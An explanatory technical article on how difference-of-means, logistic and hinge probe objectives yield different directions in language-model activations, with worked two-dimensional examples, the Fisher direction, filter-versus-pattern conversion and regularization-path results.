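# Difference-of-means, logistic and hinge probes: how the training objective changes the direction found in a language model's layers

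## What is a probe direction, and how do the three objectives find one?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to test whether it carries information about some property of the input. In a language model, that property might be whether a statement is true or a reply is deceptive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method on image-recognition networks. Interpretability researchers now routinely apply it to language models.

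Fitting a probe produces one weight for each number in the model's internal vector. The weights form a vector in the same space, and scaling it to length one gives the probe direction. Three common ways to find this direction are subtracting class averages, logistic regression, and the hinge loss of a linear support vector machine. On the same data, they can give directions that are nearly identical or close to perpendicular, even when all of them classify well.

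### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The model's layers then transform these vectors in sequence. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations, each 4,096 numbers long.

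Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper also points out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. The individual numbers in an activation therefore have no special significance, which is one reason to look for directions instead of inspecting coordinates one by one.

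A researcher has to pick a layer and a token position to train a probe on. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, picked theirs by experiment. They ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced individual activations with those from a run on the true statement about Toronto, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, and they trained their probes there. Other researchers average activations over many tokens.

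### Two classes and a score

The training data are labelled inputs from two classes. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, for example, fills the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with true and false pairings. The researcher runs the language model on each statement, saves one activation vector x, and labels it y = +1 if the statement is true (the positive class) or y = −1 if it is false (the negative class). The probe trains only on these labelled vectors, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

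The probe gives each activation a score:

score(x) = w·x + b

The inner product w·x multiplies w and x coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. The vector w holds the weights, and the number b is the bias, or intercept. The probe predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The points that score zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, and changing b slides this boundary along w without turning it. All three objectives use this score and differ only in how they set w.

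### Difference of means

The simplest choice is the average activation of the positive class minus the average activation of the negative class:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference-of-means direction requires no training. Marks and Tegmark call it a mass-mean probe, and it is also called DiffMean or DiM. When the data come in matched pairs, such as one prompt with two opposite answers, Braun notes that averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other.

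Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two true statements lie at (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones at (1, 0) and (1, 2). The class means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 1). The formula doesn't set b. A common rule puts the threshold halfway between the two projected means, as in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). The projected means are 14 and 4, so the threshold is 9, and all four statements fall on the correct side.

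The difference-of-means formula weights every example in a class equally, however easy it is to classify. It also does not account for within-class covariance, which describes how each class spreads around its mean. This omission is a main reason its direction differs from those of the trained probes.

### Logistic loss and hinge loss

The two trained objectives start from the margin, which combines an example's score with its label:

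m = y(w·x + b)

A positive margin means that the probe classifies the example correctly, and a large one means that the example lies well clear of the boundary. Training searches for the w and b that make the total loss over all examples as small as possible. The losses are:

logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − m)

Papers often write the logistic loss as a cross-entropy with labels 0 and 1, as *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does. That version turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and takes the loss to be minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s)) for a positive example and log(1 + exp(s)) for a negative one, both of which equal log(1 + exp(−m)).

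| Margin m | Position of the example | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong side of the boundary | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | right side, at the edge of the hinge margin | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | right side, far out | 0.05 | 0 |

The hinge loss is zero for any example with a margin above 1, so small changes to such an example don't change the fitted probe. The logistic loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so examples with large margins still affect the probe, though much less. The size of its slope, which measures how strongly an example affects the weights during training, falls from 0.73 at a margin of −1 to 0.05 at a margin of 3.

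Both losses usually come with an L2 penalty, a charge proportional to the squared length of w. For the hinge probe, scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a page of documentation for a widely used Python library, gives the full objective as

½ w·w + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

where a larger C means a weaker penalty. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* instead adds α‖w‖² to the average logistic loss, and there a larger α means a stronger penalty. The conventions run in opposite directions, which is easy to miss when comparing papers. A smaller trap is that scikit-learn's LinearSVC routine uses the square of the hinge loss, so two "linear SVM" probes may not have minimised the same thing.

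With language models, the penalty matters a good deal. Braun computes each steering vector from 250 pairs, or 500 activations, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always separate so few points perfectly in so many dimensions, even if the labels are random. Once it does, doubling w and b doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss further, so without a penalty the weights would grow forever. The hinge loss, by contrast, reaches zero for many different weight vectors, and the penalty selects the shortest of them. Since an example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by the length of w, the shortest vector leaves the widest gap between the classes. The strength of the penalty affects both the direction and the length of w.

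The table gives the w that each of the three objectives fits to the four invented statements. The hinge probe uses the objective above with C = 1, and the logistic probe uses the same objective with the logistic loss in place of the hinge loss. The last column gives the fitted w after one true statement, already easy to classify, moves from (5, 3) to (5, 7).

| Objective | w and its angle from the horizontal | After the move |
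|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3, 1), 18° | (3, 3), 45° |
| Logistic | (0.96, 0.09), 6° | (0.91, 0.16), 10° |
| Hinge | (1, 0), 0° | (1, 0), 0° |

The statement that moved has a hinge margin of 3 before and after, so the hinge probe's direction does not change. The logistic probe turns by a few degrees, and the difference of means turns by 27 degrees. Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on what the distant statement represents. It could be an oddity that happens to be easy to classify or a clear case of the concept, and none of the formulas includes a term that distinguishes the two.

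### A direction is less than a classifier

After the move, the difference-of-means direction (3, 3) gives the true statements scores of 12 and 36 and the false ones 3 and 9. The midpoint rule now sets the threshold at 15, which misclassifies the true statement that scores 12. A threshold of 10 classifies all four statements correctly with the same direction, so the error comes from the threshold.

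Researchers who care about directions therefore drop the threshold or neutralise it. Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall mean from their data and fit probes with no bias term. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) leaves out the bias term before comparing directions, and also converts the weights back to the original units. This conversion matters because logistic probes are often trained on standardised activations, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. A weight v on a standardised coordinate is equivalent to v divided by that standard deviation on the original coordinate, so comparing the raw v with a difference of means computed in the original coordinates would mix units. Similarly, in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) train probes on activations compressed to 64 dimensions,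 then map the weights back to the full space before comparing directions learned on different datasets. Neither conversion removes the effect of the penalty, which acted on w in the coordinates used for training.

### AUROC and cosine similarity

AUROC measures how well a direction ranks examples, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three true statements score 4, 3 and 1 and three false ones score 2, 0 and −1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 1 against 2), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Adding 100 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but it would ruin a classifier with a fixed threshold. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because logistic scores are centred at zero and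 raw difference-of-means scores are not, so no single threshold would be fair to both.

Cosine similarity compares two directions with each other. It is their inner product after each has been scaled to length one:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. The original difference of means (3, 1) and the hinge direction (1, 0) have an inner product of 3 and lengths of √10 and 1, so their cosine is 3/√10, or about 0.95. After the move, the difference of means is (3, 3) and the cosine drops to 0.71.

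All three directions in the table still have an AUROC of 1 after the move, because each ranks both true statements above both false ones. Two directions can be 45 degrees apart and still both get a perfect score on the same four points.

### What people want a direction for

One use of a probe direction is monitoring, in which a developer scores a model's activations as it runs and flags the conversations that score high for, say, deception. The probe must rank conversations correctly even when they differ from the training data, and if the system is to raise alarms, its threshold must also work on those conversations. The direction only needs to correlate reliably with deception, even if the model itself doesn't use it.

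Steering asks for something else. To steer a model is to add a vector to its activations while it runs, in order to change its output:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. Yao and colleagues, for example, added a difference-of-means vector for rhetorical questions to the residual stream of the model Qwen3-32B and asked it for a follow-up question. Another model rated how rhetorical the results were on a ten-point scale, and the ratings mostly rose with α. The threshold b isn't used here, but the size of the step matters, so Marks and Tegmark rescale each direction until adding it raises the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the four original statements, the rescaled hinge step is (3, 0) and the difference-of-means step is (3, 1). Both steps raise their own probe's score by the required amount,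 but only the difference-of-means step moves the average false activation exactly to the average true one.

The most ambitious use of a probe is as evidence that a model represents a concept. Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction. Besides measuring accuracy, they test whether a probe trained on one dataset works on others with different topics and sentence structures, and whether moving activations along its direction makes the model treat false statements as true. These tests address an earlier criticism by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that some truth probes failed on sentences containing the word "not". Such probes may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in their training data.

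*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle an instruction hierarchy, treats an accurate linear probe as the expected result, because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. It compares its probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompts. The best probe, a difference of means corrected for covariance, reached 0.97, 17 points above what the surface features could explain. That margin is a better measure of what the activations add than the margin over chance.

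## Why does logistic regression point away from the difference of means?

In the example with four statements, one distant point was enough to make the three directions differ. They can also differ without unusual examples, and however much data there is, because activations within each class vary more along some directions than others. When a high-variance direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the class difference, a classifier makes fewer errors if it tilts away from that direction. The difference of means does not tilt because it depends only on the two class averages.

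### A second feature in both classes

Marks and Tegmark illustrate the problem with a hypothetical dataset of true and false statements. The model represents truth along a direction θt and another feature along a direction θf that is not perpendicular to θt. The other feature varies from statement to statement, independently of whether the statement is true.

Plotted, these data form two clouds, one per class, both elongated along θf. The true cloud is offset from the false one by θt. The difference of means recovers θt because the feature along θf has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. But the best boundary between the clouds runs roughly parallel to θf. Logistic regression's weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so it is nearly perpendicular to θf and points well away from θt.

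This situation is probably common. Marks and Tegmark cite the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If the hypothesis is true, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular.

### The tilt in numbers

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the difference of means is (2, 0), so the second coordinate has the same average in both classes. Within each class there is noise with variance 1 in every direction, plus an extra 9 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The extra variance plays the part of the second feature. Both classes then have the within-class covariance

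Σ = [[5.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]]

Each coordinate has variance 5.5, and the 4.5 records that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The Fisher direction is the inverse of this matrix times the difference of means:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The determinant of Σ is 5.5² − 4.5² = 10, so the inverse is [[0.55, −0.45], [−0.45, 0.55]] and w = (1.1, −0.9). The cosine between w and the difference of means is 1.1/√(1.1² + 0.9²), or 0.77, so the angle between them is 39 degrees.

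The second coordinate gets a weight of −0.9 because it carries information about the noise, even though on its own it carries none about the class. When diagonal noise raises the first coordinate, it usually raises the second as well, so subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first. Noise that adds one unit to both coordinates changes the Fisher score by only 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, or 9% of the gap of 2.2 between the class averages. With the weights (1, 0), which point along the difference of means, the same noise changes the score by half the gap.

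If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the AUROC depends only on the standard deviation of the scores within a class and the gap between the two classes' average scores. It equals Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Direction | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 2 | 2.35 | 0.73 |
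| Fisher, (1.1, −0.9) | 2.2 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| Perpendicular to the extra noise, (1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The Fisher direction is the best linear direction for these two classes. It is not quite perpendicular to the diagonal with the extra noise, because the classes also differ somewhat along that diagonal, and a classifier that ignores this difference entirely does slightly worse.

The improvement from 0.73 to 0.85 depends on the noise having the same shape in new data. If the class means stayed the same but the extra noise ran along the other diagonal, (1, −1), the Fisher direction's AUROC would drop to 0.64, while the difference of means would stay at 0.73. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when they test a probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset, and use the plain difference of means on other datasets.

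### From the Fisher direction to logistic regression

Logistic regression can find the same direction without computing a covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark prove this for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data. Their theorem fixes the length of the weight vector at one, which can change the direction much as a penalty does. When the length is free, the result holds exactly.

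A logistic probe treats its score w·x + b as the log odds that x belongs to the positive class. For Gaussian classes, the true log odds come from subtracting one log density from the other. Each log density contains the quadratic term −½ x·Σ⁻¹x, and because Σ is the same for both classes, these terms cancel. Only a linear expression remains:

log odds = (μ₊ − μ₋)·Σ⁻¹x + constant

The average logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so with unlimited data and no penalty, training ends at w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). This fixes the length of w as well as its direction. In the worked example, w = (1.1, −0.9).

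Marks and Tegmark also describe the Fisher direction in terms of whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the noise variance 1 in every direction. In the worked example, whitening shrinks the noisy diagonal by a factor of √10 and leaves the other diagonal unchanged. The difference of means is then the best classifier, because no direction is noisier than another. Converting that classifier back to the original coordinates gives the Fisher direction.

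Real activations may not be Gaussian, and the two classes can have different covariances. The quadratic terms then don't cancel, so the ideal boundary is curved and a logistic probe may not match the Fisher direction. The tilt still shows up in Llama-3.1-8B, where *How Language Models Choose Sides* fits all three directions and plots each probe's score against the main axis of the remaining variation. With the difference of means, the points slope diagonally, so the score partly follows that other variation. The slope disappears with the Fisher and logistic directions. However, the three plots come from different layers, which could explain part of the contrast.

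### How large can the angle get?

In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose proved that the weight vector of any useful linear predictor is less than 90 degrees from the difference of means (Theorem 1). Here, a predictor is useful if its average loss is lower than the best loss achievable by giving every example the same score. The theorem holds for any convex loss that never increases when a positive example's score rises or a negative example's score falls, which includes the logistic and hinge losses.

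The proof is by contradiction. If the inner product is zero or negative, positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing each example's score with its class average cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because positive examples' scores rise or stay the same and negative examples' scores fall or stay the same. Every example now has the same score, so the original predictor was no better than a constant.

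A probe trained with an L2 penalty and a free intercept meets the theorem's condition on its own training data unless all its weights are zero. If it predicted no better than a constant, setting its weights to zero would remove the penalty without raising the loss.

This restriction is weak. Belrose also proves a converse, which implies for the logistic loss that any direction with a positive inner product with the difference of means, even one 89.9 degrees from it, can beat a constant predictor given a suitable length and intercept. The theorem also constrains only the loss, not how well a direction ranks examples. A few extreme examples can shift a class mean so far that a direction has a negative inner product with the difference of means but an AUROC well above 0.5. The post also derives a worst-case guarantee for steering from the same theorem.

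Deleting the difference-of-means direction from the activations removes everything a linear probe could use, even for classifiers that point in a different direction. The deletion makes the class means equal, and Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have equal means, no linear predictor with a convex loss does better than a constant. In the worked example, this means deleting the first coordinate. Deleting the Fisher direction instead leaves a gap between the class means, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.61.

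For the Fisher direction, the shape of the noise gives a sharper limit than Belrose's theorem. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance along any direction. The limit comes from the Kantorovich inequality, which Rao (2007), in *Antieigenvalues and Antisingularvalues of a Matrix and Applications to Problems in Statistics*, states as a bound on the angle between a vector and its product with a matrix. With the inverse covariance as the matrix, it becomes

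cos(difference of means, Fisher direction) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

| κ | Smallest possible cosine | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 10 | 0.57 | 55° |
| 100 | 0.20 | 79° |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 89° |

The worked example has variances of 10 and 1 along its two diagonals, so κ is 10. Its cosine of 0.77 is well above the minimum. A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler but looser lower bound of 1/κ, which is 0.1 here.

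Rao also identifies the vectors that reach the bound. For the Fisher direction, the worst case is a difference of means whose component along the noisiest axis is √κ times its component along the quietest one. Take two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 100 and 1, and a difference of means of (300, 3), so that the classes are three standard deviations apart on each coordinate. The Fisher direction is (300/10,000, 3/1) = (0.03, 3). The difference of means points almost entirely along the first coordinate and the Fisher direction almost entirely along the second, so they are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02. With Gaussian noise, both separate the classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 for the difference of means and 0.999 for the Fisher direction.

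The cosine is misleading here about how much the Fisher probe uses the first coordinate. The probe's weight on that coordinate is tiny, but the coordinate's values are large, so it contributes 0.03 × 300 = 9 to the gap between the average scores. The second coordinate also contributes 3 × 3 = 9.

Researchers rarely use the pure Fisher formula on language models. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so they usually add a small constant γ to the variance in every direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* uses γ = 10⁻⁶. Adding γ also lowers the effective κ and brings the Fisher direction closer to the difference of means, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* notes. In the worked example, γ = 10 raises the cosine between the two directions from 0.77 to 0.96. The Fisher direction that a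 paper reports therefore depends partly on its choice of γ.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals, so a classifier's weights don't reliably show where the relevant activity is, though researchers often read them that way. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the error by distinguishing filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights for reading a signal out of the data. A pattern is how much each measurement changes when the signal changes. Logistic weights and the Fisher direction are filters, and the difference of means is a pattern.

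In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first channel. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the signal.

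The signs of the weights can also mislead. CS 221M's *Probes*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of a professor who wants more students to pass the final exam. Students who pass tend to have higher grades and to have turned in more assignments, and these two features are correlated. A logistic regression on these data can give assignments a negative weight, as if students should hand in fewer, even though the difference of means is positive for both features.

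For a single signal, multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix gives its pattern, up to scale:

pattern = Σ × filter

In the worked example, Σ times (1.1, −0.9) is (6.05 − 4.05, 4.95 − 4.95), or (2, 0), which is the difference of means. The conversion works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. The second coordinate has a large weight but zero covariance with the score. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of the whole dataset instead of the within-class covariance. For the Fisher direction, both versions give a pattern along the difference of means.

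Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. A distractor made up 60% of the data, noise 30% and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. An L2 penalty raised this to 0.76, but in repeated simulations the weights were still large and negative in a corner of the grid where the signal was absent. After conversion, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every version they tried.

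The conversion is exact for the Fisher direction but only approximate for penalised or logistic probes. The approximation can be very good in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, converted the weights of 150 logistic probes from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the resulting pattern and the difference of means was 0.99, though the weights pointed in a very different direction from both.

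The difference of means and the Fisher direction are parallel exactly when the difference of means is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, as a lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* states. This means that the difference of means lies along one of the principal axes of the noise. The condition always holds when the noise is equal in every direction, and it would hold in the worked example if the class difference ran along either diagonal. Haufe and colleagues state that filters and patterns are proportional when the channels are uncorrelated, but this is not quite sufficient. The coordinates in the (300, 3) example are uncorrelated, and its two directions are still 89 degrees apart because the variances are so unequal.

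Standardising each coordinate makes their variances equal but does not remove correlations. Both coordinates in the worked example already have the same variance, so standardising them would leave the angle at 39 degrees.

### Is the difference of means the true feature direction?

It is tempting to conclude that the difference of means is the real feature direction and that a classifier finds a distorted version of it. In Marks and Tegmark's scenario this is correct, but only because of an assumption about the other feature. If an activation is a sum of a truth component, another feature and noise that averages to zero in each class, then

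difference of means = truth difference + (average of f in true statements − average of f in false statements) × θf

where f is the strength of the other feature. The last term vanishes when f has the same average in both classes, however much it varies within them. If the averages differ, the other feature is a confounder, and the difference of means mixes the two directions.

Suppose the truth difference in the worked example is (2, 0), and true statements also score 2 units higher on average along the noisy diagonal. The difference of means becomes (3.41, 1.41), which is 22.5 degrees away from the truth direction. With the same within-class covariance, the Fisher direction is about 31 degrees away on the other side. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help either method recover the truth direction.

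Marks and Tegmark's datasets have plausible confounders. In their statements about which country a city is in, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. If the model also represents how likely a text is, the difference of means for this dataset will probably include some of that feature. They discuss a similar possible confounder, "close association", which would be high whenever a statement mentions Beijing and China together. This feature would correlate with truth in ordinary statements but with falsehood in negated ones, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". In the negated dataset, the correlation between truth and text probability falls to −0.63.

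This reversal suggests pooling equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements as a remedy. If an association feature adds a vector a to the difference of means in the ordinary statements and subtracts the same vector in the negated ones, pooling cancels a and leaves the truth direction. The cancellation is partial if the two effects differ in size, and it works only for confounders whose effect reverses in the negated statements.

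No training objective can separate features that always occur together. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit for brain recordings, where the pattern for one process also includes any other process correlated with it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, their data cannot distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed". Telling those apart would require statements that are true but widely doubted, or false but widely believed.

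## When do logistic and hinge probes agree with each other, and when with the difference of means?

The match between logistic regression and the Fisher direction assumes unlimited data and no penalty. Probes on language models usually train on a few hundred or a few thousand examples with some penalty, and its strength strongly affects the direction found. A strong penalty moves both the logistic and hinge probes towards the difference of means. If the data is separable and the penalty is weak, the two probes instead approach a shared direction that depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

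### Trained probes as weighted means

Both trained probes minimise ½ w·w + C × (sum of the losses). At the minimum, the gradient with respect to w is zero. The penalty contributes w to this gradient, and each example contributes C times the slope of its loss times yx. Let a be the size of that slope at the example's margin. Rearranging gives

w = C × (sum of a·x over positive examples − sum of a·x over negative examples)

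The gradient with respect to the intercept b must also be zero, which forces the values of a to have the same total, A, in both classes. Dividing each sum by A turns it into a weighted mean:

w = C × A × (weighted mean of the positive class − weighted mean of the negative class)

If every example in a class has the same weight, this is the difference of means. The two losses assign these weights:

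logistic: a = 1/(1 + exp(m))

hinge: a = 1 if m < 1, a = 0 if m > 1, and something from 0 to 1 if m = 1

The logistic weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) derives the hinge weights from the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. The weights of examples exactly on the margin are whatever makes the total weights of the two classes equal.

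For the four invented statements, with C = 1, the weights work out as follows.

| Objective | Shares of (3, 1) and (5, 3) | Shares of (1, 0) and (1, 2) | Weighted means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | (4, 2) and (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Logistic | 85%, 15% | 46%, 54% | (3.30, 1.30) and (1, 1.08) | (2.30, 0.22) |
| Hinge | 100%, 0% | 50%, 50% | (3, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

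The true statement at (5, 3) has no weight in the hinge probe, so moving it to (5, 7) did not change that probe.

The weights also explain the tilt away from a noisy direction. In the earlier example with diagonal noise, the positive examples nearest the boundary are mostly those whose noise lowered both coordinates, and the nearest negative examples are those whose noise raised both. Giving these examples more weight lowers the positive mean on the second coordinate and raises the negative mean, so the difference between the weighted means is negative on that coordinate, even though the unweighted means are equal there.

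### The strong-penalty end

When C is tiny, w is also tiny and every score is close to b. All examples in a class then have nearly the same margin and logistic weight, so the weighted means become ordinary means. This also holds when the classes differ in size. With 100 positive and 900 negative examples, the intercept settles at log(100/900), which gives each positive example a weight of 0.9 and each negative example a weight of 0.1. The total weight is therefore 90 in each class.

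The hinge loss can't balance the classes in this way because no example can have a weight above 1. Suppose a dataset has 100 deceptive replies and 900 honest ones. With a strong penalty, each deceptive reply has a weight of 1, so the weights of the honest replies must also add up to 100. The honest replies nearest the deceptive ones get a weight of 1, those on the margin get a weight between 0 and 1, and those farther out get 0. Carmichael and Marron call the result a cropped mean difference, because it runs from the mean of the whole smaller class to the mean of a selected part of the larger one. Only outliers in the larger class can drop out of the calculation.

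With equal classes, the hinge direction doesn't merely approach the difference of means. It equals it for every C below a positive threshold. Carmichael and Marron give one threshold for this regime and another for the opposite end of the path:

C_small = 2 / (size of the larger class × D²)

C_large = 2 / G²

D is the largest distance between a positive and a negative example. G is the distance between the two classes' convex hulls (a class's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its examples). When C is below C_small, the hinge probe is a difference of means, cropped if the classes are unequal in size. When C is above C_large and the classes are separable, the hinge probe is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest possible gap on either side.

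For the four statements, D is 5 and G is 2, so the thresholds are 0.04 and 0.5. Both are sufficient but may not be necessary. The hinge direction here stays at the difference of means up to C = 0.067 and reaches the maximum-margin direction at C = 0.15. The logistic direction moves between the same two directions more gradually, as these angles from the horizontal show.

| C | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
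| 0.01 | 18° | 18° |
| 0.1 | 16° | 10° |
| 1 | 6° | 0° |
| 10 | 0.2° | 0° |

Logistic and hinge probes agree when C is very small or very large and differ most in between. Comparing them at a single value of C can therefore mix the effect of the loss with the effect of being at different points on similar regularization paths.

A strong penalty can also give the hinge probe a bad intercept even when its direction is good. If the classes are unequal and C is below half of C_small, the probe assigns every training example to the larger class. Carmichael and Marron show how this can mislead a researcher who chooses C by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Their two-dimensional example has 20 points per class, but the training portions are usually unequal, so at small C the cross-validated error jumps to about 50%, even though a probe trained on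 the full dataset still does well on new data.

They also ran a simulation in 100 dimensions, with 51 examples in one class and 50 in the other. The tuned hinge probe had an average test error of 25.95%. A better rule for setting the intercept cut this to 24.80%, but the difference of means still had a lower error, 23.95%. Choosing C by AUROC avoids the problem with the intercept because AUROC doesn't depend on it.

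### The weak-penalty end

On separable data, the logistic probe also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, credit this result to Rosset and colleagues. It happens because, when w and b are large, the examples nearest the boundary have almost all the weight, as they do for a hinge probe. Two examples with margins of 1 and 2 have logistic weights of 0.27 and 0.12, a ratio of about 2. If w and b grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20 and the ratio becomes about 22,000.

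Without a penalty, the weights on separable data never stop growing. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss, still ends up with a definite direction. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is extremely slow. For almost every dataset, the distance between the two unit vectors after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A flat-looking loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the direction has converged.

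The final direction also depends on the optimiser and on how the intercept is fitted, details that papers may treat as routine. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, can lead to a different direction. The usual way of fitting an intercept, adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every activation, can also change the direction. Gradient descent then finds the separator that minimises w·w + b², which is generally not the standard maximum-margin separator.

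Stopping early leaves the probe somewhere along the way. If training starts at zero with equal classes, every example has a weight of 0.5, so the first step points exactly along the difference of means. Further steps shift weight towards the examples near the boundary. The number of steps thus works like a penalty, and Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, make the comparison precise. Stopping after t steps of size η resembles training to the end with a penalty of (λ/2) w·w on the average loss, where

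λ = 1/(ηt)

For example, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 correspond to λ = 0.01. Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient descent direction and the matching penalised direction are never more than 45 degrees apart. This bound is too loose to treat them as interchangeable, because the difference of means and the maximum-margin direction are only 18 degrees apart for the four statements. On separable data, however, the angle eventually shrinks to zero. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, for a wide class of losses, gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the penalised solutions do, and that the direction is the same.

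Whether stopping early helps depends on how noisy the labels are. Wu and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, with partly random labels. Test error was low after an intermediate number of training steps and rose once the probe began to fit every training label. They also prove that, for a broad class of such problems, any probe that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to approach the best possible error, while one stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many. These results matter more for human ratings of tone than for statements about which country a city is in, because the labels on those statements contain little noise.

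### More dimensions than examples

Probe datasets often have fewer examples than the residual stream has dimensions, which makes almost any labelling separable. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021) explain in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* that when dimensions far outnumber examples, the equations w·x = y have an exact solution with high probability. As the penalty weakens, the logistic probe then approaches the maximum-margin direction instead of the Fisher direction, because the training data no longer contain the class overlap that kept the logistic weights finite.

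*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) trained probes on 720 moral questions to tell those framed around rules from those framed around consequences. The models had 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of questions, so perfect training accuracy is uninformative and held-out accuracy is the relevant evidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe also correctly classified every held-out question from the same benchmarks.

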